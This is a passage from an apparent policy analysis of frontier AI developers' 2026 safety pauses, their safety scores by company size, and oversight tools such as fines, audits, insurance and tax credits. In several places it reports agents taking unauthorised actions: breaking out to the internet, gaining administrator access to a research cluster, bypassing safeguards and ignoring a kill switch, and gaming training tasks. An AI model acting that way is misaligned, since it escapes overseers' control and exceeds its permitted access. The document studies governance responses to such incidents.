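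The accord sets no penalty, but breaking it could still have legal consequences. In its suit, California argues that misleading statements about safety are an unfair business practice. If that argument succeeds, a company that publicly says it follows the accord but does not might face a similar suit.

### Four explanations for the early pauses

OpenAI and Anthropic paused before any authority announced action against them. Reputation, expected legal action, security needs and sincere concern could each explain why. Depending on the reason, a company would decide differently when to act, what to stop and how much to tell the public.

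Both companies delayed announcing their training pauses, which suggests they did not pause mainly to protect their reputations. OpenAI said on 21 July that new controls would slow its research, but it did not announce its two-week training pause until 18 August. Anthropic waited until 31 August, and Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported the pause as news the next day. OpenAI also began halting the evaluation on 19 July, a day before it linked its agents to Hugging Face, so it can't have taken that first step to manage the scandal. Reputation better explains why both companies later published long accounts of their repairs and invited outside reviewers.

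There is little evidence that fear of the law made the companies more cautious as official interest grew, or more guarded in public. OpenAI restarted its largest training run on 28 August, within days of the states' demand for answers. It also wrote that the break-in "should never have occurred", an admission that most defence lawyers would have advised against.

However, OpenAI had good reason to expect legal trouble from the first day. Hugging Face had already gone to law enforcement, and Florida was already suing. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), relaying a Politico report, says that OpenAI had signed a binding agreement with Bonta in 2025 that included security commitments, and that Bonta said his office had been engaged with the incident "since the start". Private contact with his office could have influenced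 the pauses, and the public dates would not show it. OpenAI was also keeping the federal government informed. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) quotes a White House official as saying that the company had volunteered its plans to delay the model.

Security need best fits the developers' choices about which work to stop and when to restart it. A company repairing a dangerous weakness would halt the work most like the incident, fix the weakness and then resume. OpenAI went through its halted research one workload at a time and gave priority to safety research. Anthropic restarted its internal cyber evaluations after building a monitor that could block an agent's attempt to leave the test, but kept some training environments paused until staff could review them. OpenAI also had a self-interested reason to hurry, because its agents had gained administrator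 access to one of its research clusters.

The need for security doesn't explain why the companies found the problem so late. On 5 July OpenAI opened a security case after its agents had caused an outage. It repaired the affected system and restarted the evaluations within days, although a team had seen unauthorised internet access in May. OpenAI says the people handling the July case did not know how serious the earlier signs were. Anthropic's first known incident was in January, but the company began looking for incidents only after OpenAI's announcement in July. Publicity may therefore have affected Anthropic mainly by alerting it to a possible problem, rather than by making it fear exposure. Johnson's workplace-safety study had to separate the same two effects.

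A developer that is sincerely concerned about safety should take expensive precautions even when outsiders don't know about them. Anthropic says that in February it discarded three days of training on one model after seeing signs that the model was gaming its tasks. In April it froze changes to its training environments for about a month, and it moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. There was no scandal at the time. But Anthropic gave this account in August, when it had strong reason to appear careful, and better security also protects its trade secrets. OpenAI went beyond repairing a faulty test when it put its largest run on a long hold and shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. Concern for safety could plausibly explain both decisions, but so could fear of a second scandal.

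The need for security therefore best explains the first few days of the pauses, and a mix of concern and reputational pressure probably extended them. Expected legal action may have contributed throughout, but its effect can't be separated out using the dates in the table. OpenAI's late September pause came after California had opened its investigation, but it also followed new problems with OpenAI's agents. Tom's Hardware reports that one had bypassed several safeguards and failed to respond to a "kill switch".

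The summer pauses also complicate the argument that competition always keeps developers from holding back. OpenAI and Anthropic each paused some training before either had publicly announced a pause, so neither had a public assurance that the other would wait. But OpenAI restarted its largest run less than six weeks after it discovered the break-in, and both companies kept some training going throughout. Each risked a few weeks of its lead, far less than it would have risked under the open-ended wait that Anthropic had removed from its policy in February.

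## Whether large and small developers respond differently

OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their work after the agent incidents of 2026. Both are rich and closely watched, so their behaviour is little evidence of how a start-up with 50 employees would react to a scandal or a subpoena. Two plausible views of such a start-up lead to opposite predictions.

### Visibility and dependence

According to the visibility hypothesis, large developers respond more to reputational pressure because more people notice what they do and they have more valuable reputations to protect. Under this hypothesis, small developers attract little notice, so they change their conduct mainly when an authority makes a direct legal demand.

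According to the dependence hypothesis, small developers fear scandal more than large ones do because they get most of their money from a few customers and investors. A large developer can lose one customer or investor with little effect on its finances.

Suppose a large developer would lose 1% of its revenue if a skipped test became public, while Tarn Labs, the invented start-up, would lose 25% because its hospital customer would leave. If the large developer has a 60% chance of exposure, its expected loss is 0.6% of revenue. Tarn's expected loss is a larger share of revenue if its chance of exposure is above 2.4%. Small developers could therefore expect to lose a larger share of revenue even if outsiders notice far less of what they do. This holds only if the hospital objects to the skipped test.

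Both hypotheses are about how much a company changes when the pressure changes, not how careful it was to begin with. Suppose a scandal leads a large developer to test 85% of its models instead of 80%, and a small one to test 40% instead of 20%. A rater who compares them afterwards will find the large developer more careful, although the small one's testing rate rose by four times as many percentage points. All the company data below come from comparisons like this, so they can make one hypothesis look more plausible but can't test either directly.

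### The scores regrouped by size

The table groups companies by their current size and averages each group's scores from the White House study by Wang and colleagues, the framework assessment by Stelling and colleagues, and the summer 2026 AI Safety Index. It also counts how many signatories in each group had, by the end of 2025, published the framework they promised in Seoul.

| Group | White House commitments | Seoul frameworks published | Framework score | AI Safety Index (out of 4.3) |
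|---|---|---|---|---|
| Established technology groups | 53% (10 companies) | 7 of 9 | 18% (7 companies) | 1.40 (3 companies) |
| OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI | 82% (xAI did not sign) | 3 of 3 | 28% | 1.86 |
| Smaller developers | 39% (4 companies) | 2 of 8 | 9.5% (2 companies) | 0.56 (3 companies) |

The smaller developers come last in every column, as the visibility hypothesis predicts. But the established groups, which include Google, Microsoft and Amazon, score below the three younger companies, so scores don't simply rise with size. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) had already described a clear divide, with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind above the rest, including Meta and Alibaba.

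The White House result also depends on whether OpenAI and Anthropic are classified as start-ups, which they were by most definitions when they signed in 2023. If they are, the six start-ups and the ten publicly listed companies both average 53.3%.

Wang and colleagues found a much sharper division between members and non-members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for companies working on advanced models. Its six members at the time were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon. They averaged 74%, while the other ten signatories averaged 41%. Splitting both groups by size gives these averages:

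| | Listed companies | Start-ups |
|---|---|---|
| Forum members | 71% (4 companies) | 82% (2 companies) |
| Non-members | 42% (6 companies) | 39% (4 companies) |

Among non-members, size makes almost no difference, and among members the start-ups did better. (The study's text gives Palantir and Scale AI slightly lower totals than its detailed results do, but using them would lower the non-members' average by only about one point.)

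Joining the Forum probably didn't cause the gap. Membership earned a company roughly one of the 30 available points, for belonging to a body that shares information about risks. Companies mostly join because they are building frontier models, which also gives them more reason to test for severe dangers than a company like Adobe or Salesforce has.

### Who kept the Seoul promise

The Seoul signatories are better evidence for the visibility hypothesis. Ten of the 12 larger signatories published a safety framework, compared with two of the eight smaller ones. If size made no difference, a gap this wide would arise by chance about 2% of the time. That figure overstates the evidence, because companies copy each other and because xAI and Anthropic were much smaller when they signed than they are now.

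Home country could explain much of the same pattern, so the next table separates the two.

| Framework published by the end of 2025 | Larger signatories | Smaller signatories |
|---|---|---|
| American | 8 of 9 | 1 of 2 |
| Other countries | 2 of 3 | 1 of 6 |

Larger signatories kept the promise more often in both rows, and American signatories kept it more often in both columns. Both size and country may therefore matter, though two of the four cells contain three companies or fewer.

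Inflection AI, one of the two smaller American signatories, had lost its leaders and most of its staff to Microsoft two months before the summit. It no longer planned to build frontier models, so it had little reason to write a framework for them.

The larger companies that failed to publish the framework they promised at Seoul still published related documents. According to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, IBM summarised its existing AI governance practices and Samsung released a safety framework for AI that runs on its devices. Neither document fulfils the promise, but both companies apparently wanted to have something to show. METR lists nothing from the six smaller companies that missed the deadline. We would expect this difference if large companies worry more than small ones about appearing to break their word.

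### Large companies with low scores

Apple has one of the most valuable brands in the world, but it documented only four of the 30 White House indicators, the lowest score of any signatory. The scoring method partly explains the low score, because companies that make no image or sound models automatically receive four points for labelling. With those points, Apple would have scored 27%, still the lowest.

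Apple earned one of its four points for protecting privacy, which it advertises heavily, and Anthropic did not earn that point. A famous company may protect its reputation mainly on the subjects its customers associate with it, and few people buy a phone because of the maker's work on AI risk. How well known a company is, therefore, is a poor guide to the reputational pressure it faces on a particular safety commitment.

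xAI is harder to reconcile with the visibility hypothesis, because AI is its main business. Journalists follow Elon Musk constantly, and by mid-2026 the company belonged to a much larger group, which is why MITSMR Middle East's *Anthropic tops 2026 AI Safety Index* calls it SpaceXAI. Its Index score was 0.65, below that of the Chinese start-up Z.ai. The reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team, and they criticised the reported use of its Grok model to produce sexual images of people, including minors.

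xAI's commitments also became weaker while people were watching. Stelling and colleagues report that its draft framework contained specific capability thresholds. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without the model card, or safety report, that its promise to share test results would have led readers to expect. The model exceeded the draft's thresholds for hacking ability. In August, xAI published a final framework without those thresholds. Publicity evidently doesn't move a company whose owner is willing to ignore it.

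### The supposedly small publishers

Magic, Cohere, Naver and G42 all published frameworks, although none is among the best-known AI developers. Only Magic and Cohere are small in the usual sense. Naver and G42 are small only in their share of the frontier AI market. Naver runs South Korea's leading search engine and has billions of dollars in revenue, and G42 is an Abu Dhabi technology group with thousands of employees and close ties to the state.

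SaferAI gave G42's framework a score of 24%, behind only Anthropic's and OpenAI's, and its 38% for risk governance was higher than OpenAI's. But SaferAI had helped write G42's framework. That may have made the scoring more generous, or G42 may have learned what good risk management looks like. If the second explanation is right, some low scores reflect a lack of expertise more than a lack of pressure, and outside help would raise them.

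Magic's framework scored only 11%, but it contained seven of the nine elements that METR looked for, more than xAI's (six) or Nvidia's (five). It also had conditions for halting development, which Amazon's and xAI's lacked. A start-up can thus make a promise that much richer companies avoid. But the promise may have constrained Magic little, since Magic was further than they were from having a model dangerous enough to trigger it.

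Cohere had the lowest framework score. It excluded radiological and nuclear risks, as well as models that act or copy themselves autonomously, because it considered the research on them immature and often unclear about how harm would occur. According to METR, Cohere instead covered malware, child sexual exploitation, illegal discrimination and insecure code. Cohere sells mainly to businesses, and a bank that uses its models would worry about discriminatory decisions and insecure code long before it worried about a model copying itself. This fits the dependence hypothesis, with the important qualification that a few powerful customers make a developer careful specifically about harms that could reach them.

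### Other explanations for the scores

OpenAI and Anthropic take the top two places in the White House study, the framework assessment and the Index. The founders of both publicly made safety part of the company's purpose. That could explain their scores better than wealth does, since Amazon and Apple are much richer. But xAI failed even though its founder, Musk, has warned about dangerous AI for over a decade. Founders' convictions also can't explain why Google and Microsoft did much better than Apple and Adobe on the White House commitments.

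Business models explain some of the differences among companies outside the Forum. Six of the ten sell mainly to businesses or governments: Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce and Scale AI. They averaged 47% on the White House commitments, compared with 31% for the other four, or 37% without Apple. The gap was wider for public reporting, at 64% compared with 39%. But none of the ten had published safety evaluations, while five of the six Forum members had. Here too, business customers seem to encourage documentation more than testing for severe dangers.

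Developers that let anyone download their models also tend to get low grades. In the Index, Mistral, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai averaged 0.64, while Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI averaged 1.90. Meta, which has used both approaches, scored 1.32. In one of the few public comments from a smaller developer, Mistral responded to coming last by saying the Index's framework didn't suit its approach to developing models, according to an AFP report carried by NDTV.

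Mistral has a point about some of the indicators, because a developer can't monitor a model that runs on someone else's computer or restore safeguards that a user has removed. But it can test the model before release, and testing matters more when the developer can't recall the model afterwards. Nvidia releases many open models and still published a framework, so releasing open models doesn't prevent a company from keeping its Seoul promise.

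The four open developers are also all Chinese or French, while their natural comparisons are four American companies, so the Future of Life Institute's scores can't separate the effect of open release from that of home country. Because the institute graded no small American company and no large European one, only the Chinese companies allow even a rough comparison by size.

### How size could affect a developer's conduct

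A safety programme has fixed costs. Suppose competent testing costs $5 million a year regardless of a company's sales. That is 25% of revenue for a developer with $20 million in sales, 1% for one with $500 million and 0.025% for one with $20 billion. The smallest company might care as much about its reputation as the largest and still do less testing.

Writing a safety framework costs far less than carrying it out. METR's *Published company policies* offers sample drafts, including one for developers that haven't reached the frontier, and invites companies to ask for help. Cost alone is therefore a weak excuse for publishing no framework, though it is a better reason to make few promises, since each one may require staff and computing time.

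Fixed costs also affect the scores. A large company has people to write reports, and raters give it credit for what they can read. Stelling and colleagues scored only the frameworks, partly because companies that publish more would otherwise have had an advantage. Magic, Naver and Cohere still took the last three places, so differences in how much else companies publish can't fully explain the gap in scores.

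Press and ratings attention doesn't depend only on revenue. The Future of Life Institute chose companies for the Index mainly by their models' rank on a public leaderboard in April 2026, their continued investment and their region. It kept DeepSeek for one more edition even though the company had dropped out of the top tier. Magic, Cohere and Safe Superintelligence received no grade. A small developer with an impressive model therefore gets noticed, while a secretive one can spend billions of dollars without releasing anything that raters can examine. Under the visibility hypothesis, only a direct legal demand would influence a company like that. Safe Superintelligence may be the best example, but it has published too little for anyone to test this.

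Investors and partners can press a small company in private. Microsoft tied its $1.5 billion investment in G42 in 2024 to a binding agreement on secure and responsible AI, and G42 also needed American permission to buy advanced chips. Either the agreement or the need for permission could explain G42's unusually thorough framework. Pressure from funders works only if they want safety. Musk controls xAI and could support it through his other companies, so xAI depends heavily on him and has no outside funder able to insist on a stronger framework.

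Legal exposure can't explain the Seoul results in any simple way, because Magic and Cohere published their frameworks before any American law could fine a company for lacking one. The state laws' exemption for smaller developers may matter more from now on. It will probably lead raters to find more frameworks among large developers, whether or not those companies care more about either pressure.

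Mistral comes closest to the small developer in the visibility hypothesis. It broke its Seoul promise to publish a framework and didn't answer the Index survey, although Max Tegmark, the Future of Life Institute's president, told AFP that his staff had contacted it "many, many times". But Mistral signed the European Code of Practice, which is tied to binding law. Meta, by contrast, published a framework, answered the survey and refused to sign the Code.

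The contrast may reflect the companies' sizes, but nationality explains it almost as well. Mistral is the best-known AI company in the European Union and has good reason to stay friendly with European officials, while Meta has fought them over several other laws.

### Chinese developers under domestic rules

China provides a partial test of whether applying the same legal requirement to large and small companies makes their responses more similar. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama et al., 2026) explains that regulations from August 2023 require any provider of a public generative AI service that could influence opinion or mobilise people to register its model and pass a security assessment before release. The provider must show, among other things, that the model upholds "core socialist values", avoids discrimination and is reasonably reliable.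 A recommended national standard from 2025 sets out tests and covers 31 categories of risk.

Alibaba has over 100,000 employees and Z.ai is much smaller, but they scored 0.87 and 0.88 in the Index. The Future of Life Institute concluded that both ratings largely reflected the Chinese regulatory environment. It also criticised both companies for "complete passivity" in leaving the most extreme risks to government guidance. The visibility hypothesis predicts that small developers will wait for instructions from the state, but Alibaba did so too. In China, this passivity seems to have more to do with the political system than with company size.

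The two scores may be close partly because the institute gave the reviewers an explanation of Chinese law, which may have led them to credit both companies for obeying the same rules. DeepSeek was subject to those rules too but scored only 0.47, so the law didn't bring all Chinese companies to the same level.

Seventeen Chinese companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, also made a voluntary pledge in December 2024 to assess their models before release and keep testing them afterwards. Zhang and colleagues cite a survey by Concordia AI, a Beijing-based organisation, which found that only three of 13 Chinese developers had published the results of risk evaluations. DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for hacking and self-replication, but it didn't publish the results.

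Zhang and colleagues note that China's binding rules mainly target harmful content and security problems, with little on catastrophic risks. The rules also apply to small companies, so Chinese developers of any size may comply with the law and still do little about the dangers covered by Western safety frameworks.

Unlike Alibaba, Z.ai also answered the institute's survey, and its chief executive, Peng Zhang, signed the October 2025 statement calling for a ban on superintelligence. Some employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed too, but no other graded company's leadership did. A small company can evidently take a public position that larger competitors avoid, though signing a statement is a much smaller sacrifice than holding back a model.

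### Data that would separate the hypotheses

These comparisons each cover nine to 20 companies, most at a single point in time, and their scores mainly measure what companies disclose. None of the comparisons shows how a developer of any size responded to a penalty. They are reasonably good evidence that smaller developers publish less about severe risks, but they can't establish that smaller developers care less about their reputations or more about the law.

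Better evidence about legal pressure may already exist in the EU's files on the August 2026 requests for missing training-data summaries. The AI Office could publish each company's rough size, the date of the request and the date the summary appeared. Suppose 15 of the companies were large and 15 small, and that 12 of the large ones and six of the small ones published within three months. If size made no difference, a gap at least that wide would occur about 6% of the time, so a sample of 30 companies could reliably detect only a large difference.

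The $500 million revenue threshold could also help separate the effect of fines from that of reputation. A developer that crosses it in 2027 becomes subject to California's main fine at the start of 2028, but customers and journalists have no reason to treat the developer differently that week. If such companies began to test more in January, the threat of a fine would be the likely cause. The main difficulty is that only one or two developers may cross the threshold in a year, and they could start preparing months earlier.

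To measure the effect of reputational pressure, a rating organisation could send its provisional grades to a randomly chosen half of the companies three months before the rest. It could then check whether the early recipients improved sooner, and whether the difference was greater for large or small companies. This would work best if the grades measured something other than documents, such as the number of days outside evaluators spent with each model before its release.

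## What the evidence implies for the design of oversight

Lawmakers are choosing rules before anyone has collected such data. On 18 November 2026, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, published recommendations that go well beyond SB 53. According to Random Length News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026), the state rather than the companies would set minimum safety standards, independent testers would check models throughout training and use, and officials could order an emergency shutdown. Wiblin points out in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* that none of this is law and that the legislature does not return until 7 December.

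A new rule is most useful if it makes a safety lapse easier to discover, or makes discovery damaging to the company even when the lapse endangered only third parties. Many available rules do only one of these.

### Fines and the companies they cover

California's fixed fine deters a company less as the company grows. A fine set as a share of revenue grows with the company's revenue, but it has little effect on a laboratory funded mainly by investors. If such a laboratory earns $2 million a year and spends $1 billion on research, 3% of its revenue is $60,000. The EU's maximum fine is always at least €15 million, which is enough to matter to such a laboratory but could ruin a small company. Lawmakers could avoid both problems by capping fines at 3% of revenue or research spending, whichever is higher. The laboratory would then risk a $30 million fine, and a company that earns $2 million and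 spends $2 million on research would risk $60,000.

Revenue may have little to do with the offence, however. A group that earns $400 billion a year, mostly from advertising, could be fined up to $12 billion for filing an incident report late. Officials could ask for less, but if the maximum is absurdly high, they may hesitate to bring a case at all. Counting only AI revenue would help, but it would lead to long arguments about how much of a search engine's income comes from AI.

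The same laboratory shows a problem with the rules on who is covered. Legislators added SB 53's revenue threshold to spare smaller start-ups, according to the California State Assembly analysis. That aim is reasonable because fixed compliance costs weigh more on small companies, but the threshold also spares a laboratory with billions of dollars and no product. A compute threshold alone would cover that laboratory, but it would also cover a growing number of smaller companies as computing gets cheaper.

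Anthropic has proposed a better test in a draft federal bill. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that the framework behind the bill would cover developers of very large models with more than $500 million in yearly AI revenue or a yearly AI research budget above $1 billion. A developer of such models with no sales would therefore be covered if it spent $2 billion a year on AI research, but not if it spent $900 million.

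Anthropic has an interest in the outcome. Its bill would override some state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. Under the bill, the government could stop a model only by persuading a federal judge that the model could foreseeably cause a disaster soon, defined as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The either-or test is still an improvement on California's, and a legislature could adopt it without the rest of the bill.

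Cheap duties, such as reporting incidents and protecting whistleblowers, can reasonably depend on compute alone, because the danger comes from the model, not from the company's sales. Expensive duties, such as annual audits, should depend on what the company can afford.

### How detailed the rules should be

In November 2026 the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, published *Trust but Verify* to guide California's implementation of SB 53. Ziosi and twelve co-writers, led by Carnegie's Scott Singer, support the law's basic approach, in which companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, and public bodies check it. They say California must get two decisions right at the start, which companies to cover and how detailed frameworks should be, because these will shape how the state manages AI risks for years. They warn of entrenching bad policies by acting too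 early, but also of leaving people exposed by acting too late.

They are more definite about incidents. They want California to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious ones, and to work out how to sort urgent reports from routine ones. They also call for more capacity to evaluate models and for a response to AI that automates its own development.

Several contributors have since joined organisations with a stake in the subject, as disclosed in the report. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar is now at Anthropic, and Dean Ball, who was in the advisory group, is at OpenAI. Michael Chen has joined California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports. Two other writers have joined the grant-maker Coefficient Giving. All of them finished their work on the report before moving. These moves don't make the analysis wrong, but readers should know that two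 people who advised on how to supervise OpenAI and Anthropic later joined those companies.

*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) recommends starting mostly with principles, such as "models should be secure", while regulators and outside experts watch companies closely. Regulators would then add specific rules, such as an order to run a particular test, as knowledge improves. Principles are harder to enforce, but they last longer than specific rules, which soon go out of date and encourage box-ticking. This advice assumes that developers know most about safety but have incentives that differ from the public's, and that regulators can judge a company's practices better than they can prescribe them.

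California has adopted the principles without much of the supervision meant to accompany them. This is probably the worst way to adopt only part of the approach, because a company can decide for itself whether it has complied with a vague duty if nobody checks.

Legislatures could write some specific rules now, particularly on governance, where most frameworks fell furthest short of best practice. For example, they could require developers to have an internal audit team. But writing a particular biology test into law would be unwise, since Anthropic's models already pass most of the quick ones.

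California generally gives developers 15 days to report an incident. Illinois will allow 72 hours, or 24 if people are in imminent danger, according to the National Law Review. A developer with three security engineers can send a short notice in that time but not a full analysis, so regulators should require very little information in the first report.

From 2027, California will publish summaries of the reports without naming the companies (Reason Foundation, *California's AI law works by staying narrow*). Anonymity gives companies less reason to withhold details, but it also protects the company responsible from reputational damage. The state could keep the first report confidential and, once the developer has fixed the weakness, publish an account that names the company.

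### Disclosure that outsiders can check

Developers already publish a great deal, but in forms that are hard to compare. The dispute over OpenAI's missing risk tiers arose because the company had used different scales in two documents describing its methods. Every developer could fill in a standard form for each model, reporting the same facts: which dangers it tested for, on which version, for how many days, who did the testing, what they found, and whether the company departed from its framework. It would be easier to prove that an entry was false than that a developer had broken a promise to test "appropriately".

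The closest existing legal requirement is a basic report on each new model, but it covers the wrong facts, such as languages and output types. Large developers must also summarize their risk assessments, but they do so in their own words.

A public disclosure form takes little work to fill in, so it suits small developers. It may also affect them more than large ones, because journalists rarely read a start-up's 40-page framework but would notice a blank box. But companies would probably adapt their testing to the form and neglect dangers it left out. A regulator would have to revise it every year or so, and companies would still have to give security details to officials privately.

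Disclosure also does not influence customers who don't mind a danger to strangers. Standard data would mainly help people who already care, such as watchdogs, prosecutors, insurers and some employees.

### Independent audits

Companies fill in their own forms, and an audit addresses that weakness in a way that no form can. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, says in its briefing *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that SB 53 offers "no systematic way to verify compliance". The bill once included independent audits starting in 2030, but the California Legislature dropped them.

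Illinois is the first state to require independent audits of large frontier developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). From 2028, these developers must hire an independent auditor every year, and a company that later becomes a large frontier developer has 90 days to do so. The auditor must have demonstrated expertise in frontier-model safety and no financial conflict of interest. It judges whether the company substantially complies with the Act and whether its internal controls work. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted version of it, and send both to the attorney general and the state's emergency agency. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a move from transparency to verification.

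Audits make officials more likely to discover a violation but do not increase the fine. Suppose an audit raises the chance that officials learn of a skipped test from 20% to 90%, and half of the cases they learn of end in the $1 million fine for a first violation. The expected fine rises from $100,000 to $450,000. By the earlier estimate, a developer with $20 billion in revenue gains about $77 million by skipping a four-week test, far more than the expected fine. For such a company, the audit's value lies in the published findings, the lawsuits that might draw on them, and most executives' reluctance to have a breach on record.

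Auditors also check a company against a framework it wrote itself, so a developer that promises little can pass easily. Newsom's proposed minimum standards would address this and make audits much more useful.

The developer chooses and pays its auditor, who may want the contract again next year. A state could instead assign auditors from a public list, and California is building something close to one. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) describes two recent laws. One creates a register of AI auditors from 2029, with standards for their independence, and the other creates a voluntary class of state-approved verifiers. Neither requires developers to be audited. Illinois' audits will begin a year before California's register, and few organisations are yet qualified to do them. Some of those have already advised the companies they would be judging, as SaferAI did with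 G42.

The Illinois duty does not apply to small developers. If an audit costs $2 million, it would take 4% of revenue from a company with $50 million in sales and 0.01% from one with $20 billion. A shorter audit every few years, or after an incident, would be fairer to a small company with a frontier model.

### Whistleblowers and changes to a framework

Employees may know about a skipped test months before any auditor arrives. SB 53's strongest whistleblower protections cover only staff who handle serious risks. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports criticism that late amendments narrowed who qualifies and weakened the safeguards. The limit on who qualifies matters because the person who notices a problem may have a different job. If the OpenAI staff who saw agents reach the internet in May 2026 had been ordinary infrastructure engineers,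 they might have had to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

SB 53 also requires large developers to give covered employees an anonymous way to report dangers internally. Illinois requires one too, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) lists the Illinois law's stronger internal reporting rules among its distinctive features. An anonymous channel protects employees less in a small company. If three people at a start-up run the safety tests, the chief executive will guess which of them complained, so those employees need an outside office to call and protection from dismissal afterwards.

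Legislators could extend whistleblower protection to all staff and contractors at any frontier developer at little cost. Companies may object that workers facing dismissal for poor performance could file safety complaints to protect their jobs, or that workers could reveal trade secrets. The first problem exists in every industry with whistleblower laws. Legislators can reduce the second by protecting only reports made to officials or to designated people inside the company, as SB 53 largely does.

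California and Illinois require developers to justify changes to their safety frameworks so that commitments last, but the 30-day rule lets a developer publish its justification after releasing the model. Requiring 30 days' notice before a weaker rule takes effect would be more useful. The developer should also have to say which protection it is removing and whether any model in development would have triggered the old rule. The duty should cover "clarifications" as well, since OpenAI explained its reading of an ambiguous safeguard in a note to a system card. Changes that only tighten a framework could take effect immediately.

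Requiring advance notice would probably not stop a determined company from changing its safety commitments. Anthropic explained the 2026 rewrite of its commitments at length, faced criticism and kept the new text. A waiting period would mainly give officials, staff and business customers time to act before a release. But developers may promise less if promises become harder to withdraw, which is another reason a legal minimum would be valuable.

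### Insurance

Insurance could put a price on the harm to third parties that customers ignore. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) explains when it would make companies more careful. Insurance by itself makes them less careful because someone else pays for the damage, which economists call moral hazard. It reduces harm only if the insurer does enough to offset this, for example by inspecting the company, charging more for bad practice, leaving part of each loss with the company, or refusing cover.

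The start-up in the earlier example has $50 million in assets and skips a $2 million precaution that would halve a 1% chance of a $1 billion accident. Suppose the law requires it to insure the full $1 billion. Ignoring the insurer's costs and profit, a fair premium is $10 million without the precaution and $5 million with it, so the start-up saves $5 million by spending $2 million. But if the insurer can't tell whether the precaution is in place, it has to charge the same either way. The start-up then skips the precaution, and has even less reason to take it than before, because an accident would no longer wipe out its own $50 million.

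Trout expects the largest benefit for catastrophes that hurt people other than a product's buyers, because markets already discourage harm to buyers. He doubts that suitable insurance will appear without intervention. Insurers have sometimes underpriced risks to win customers, or encouraged customers to comply superficially and hide information. He therefore favours a narrow legal requirement to insure against catastrophic risks, with a specialised insurer covering the few major developers. Ideally, the developers would own this insurer as a mutual, giving each a reason to object if another is reckless. The requirement would rule out pure captives, which are owned by the company they insure and so leave the risk with it.

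Insurers have no loss record from which to price an AI catastrophe, and a wrong price could reward the riskier company. Insurance also needs a liability to cover, and SB 53 creates no new liability for harm, as Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025) notes. A legislature would probably have to settle who is liable for which harms before an insurance mandate could work. A $10 million premium might also put a start-up with $20 million in sales out of business, which is either an unfair barrier or an accurate price for the danger it creates. Trout works for a company that underwrites AI risks, although he states that it did not fund the research.

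### Rewards

Governments can also reward caution. *Catalytic Regulation* (Arbel, 2026) proposes tax credits for safety research, tax credits for customers who buy certified models, preference in government purchasing, and public honours. Arbel models the research credit on the Orphan Drug Act of 1983, which rewarded research into rare diseases. Drug companies had plenty of money but were spending it elsewhere. Arbel sees the same problem at OpenAI, which promised a safety team 20% of the computing power it had secured and, by his account, gave it 1% or 2%.

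It is hard to decide what counts as safety research, since work that makes a model more reliable often makes it more capable too. Arbel concedes this but thinks it would be irrational for companies to build elaborate schemes around a modest subsidy. However, companies could claim the credit without any scheme, for research they would have done anyway. Suppose a developer already spends $100 million a year on qualifying work, and a 20% credit leads it to spend $110 million. The government would pay $22 million for $10 million of extra research. A credit only for spending above the previous year's level would waste less. A start-up with no taxable profit would get nothing from either version unless the government paid the credit in cash.

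Credits for buyers are more promising because they address the weakest part of reputational pressure, which is that buyers have little selfish reason to care about tests that protect strangers. Arbel suggests a credit of perhaps 10%, so a hospital that pays $10 million a year for a model would save $1 million by choosing a certified one. Credits work only if the certificates are reliable, so they also require competent auditors.

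Government purchasing could do the same, but officials may want other things from a supplier. The Pentagon, for example, dropped Anthropic for insisting on limits. Honours cost little and might appeal to researchers. Arbel points out that workplaces in an American government recognition scheme have injury rates about 50% below their industries' averages. But the scheme admits workplaces that already meet high standards, so the comparison is weak evidence of its effect.

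### The case against heavier penalties

Heavy rules can protect the companies that lawmakers want to restrain, because fixed compliance costs burden new competitors most. Exemptions reduce this problem but leave some dangerous models lightly supervised. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues for starting with mandatory transparency because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. Reason Foundation likewise thinks a narrow law leaves room to experiment.

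Large fines also give developers more reason to hide violations. Suppose a developer finds its own violation, the fine is $600 million and officials have a 10% chance of discovering it. Keeping quiet has an expected cost of $60 million, so the developer has a financial reason to report the violation only if reporting costs less than that. A legislature that raises fines should therefore also raise the chance of discovery or offer a steep discount for prompt reporting, which in this example would have to exceed 90%. California used OpenAI's own disclosures in its lawsuit, which may already have made other developers less willing to disclose.

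A third concern is that penalties may suppress risks worth taking. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) examines this with a model of two developers racing for a prize. A careless developer works *s* times as fast as a careful one but, with probability *p*, suffers a disaster and loses everything. Suppose *s* is 1.5 and the prize averages $100 million for each stage of a careful developer's work. The table gives one developer's average result per stage in millions of dollars, leaving out some small costs and sales along the way.

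| Chance of disaster | Both careful | Both careless | Careless against a careful competitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50 | 60 | 120 |
| 50% | 50 | 37.5 | 75 |
| 90% | 50 | 7.5 | 15 |

A careful developer facing a careless one earns roughly nothing, because it loses the race. There are three regions:

- When *p* is below 1 − 1/*s*, here 33%, the developers do best if both take risks.
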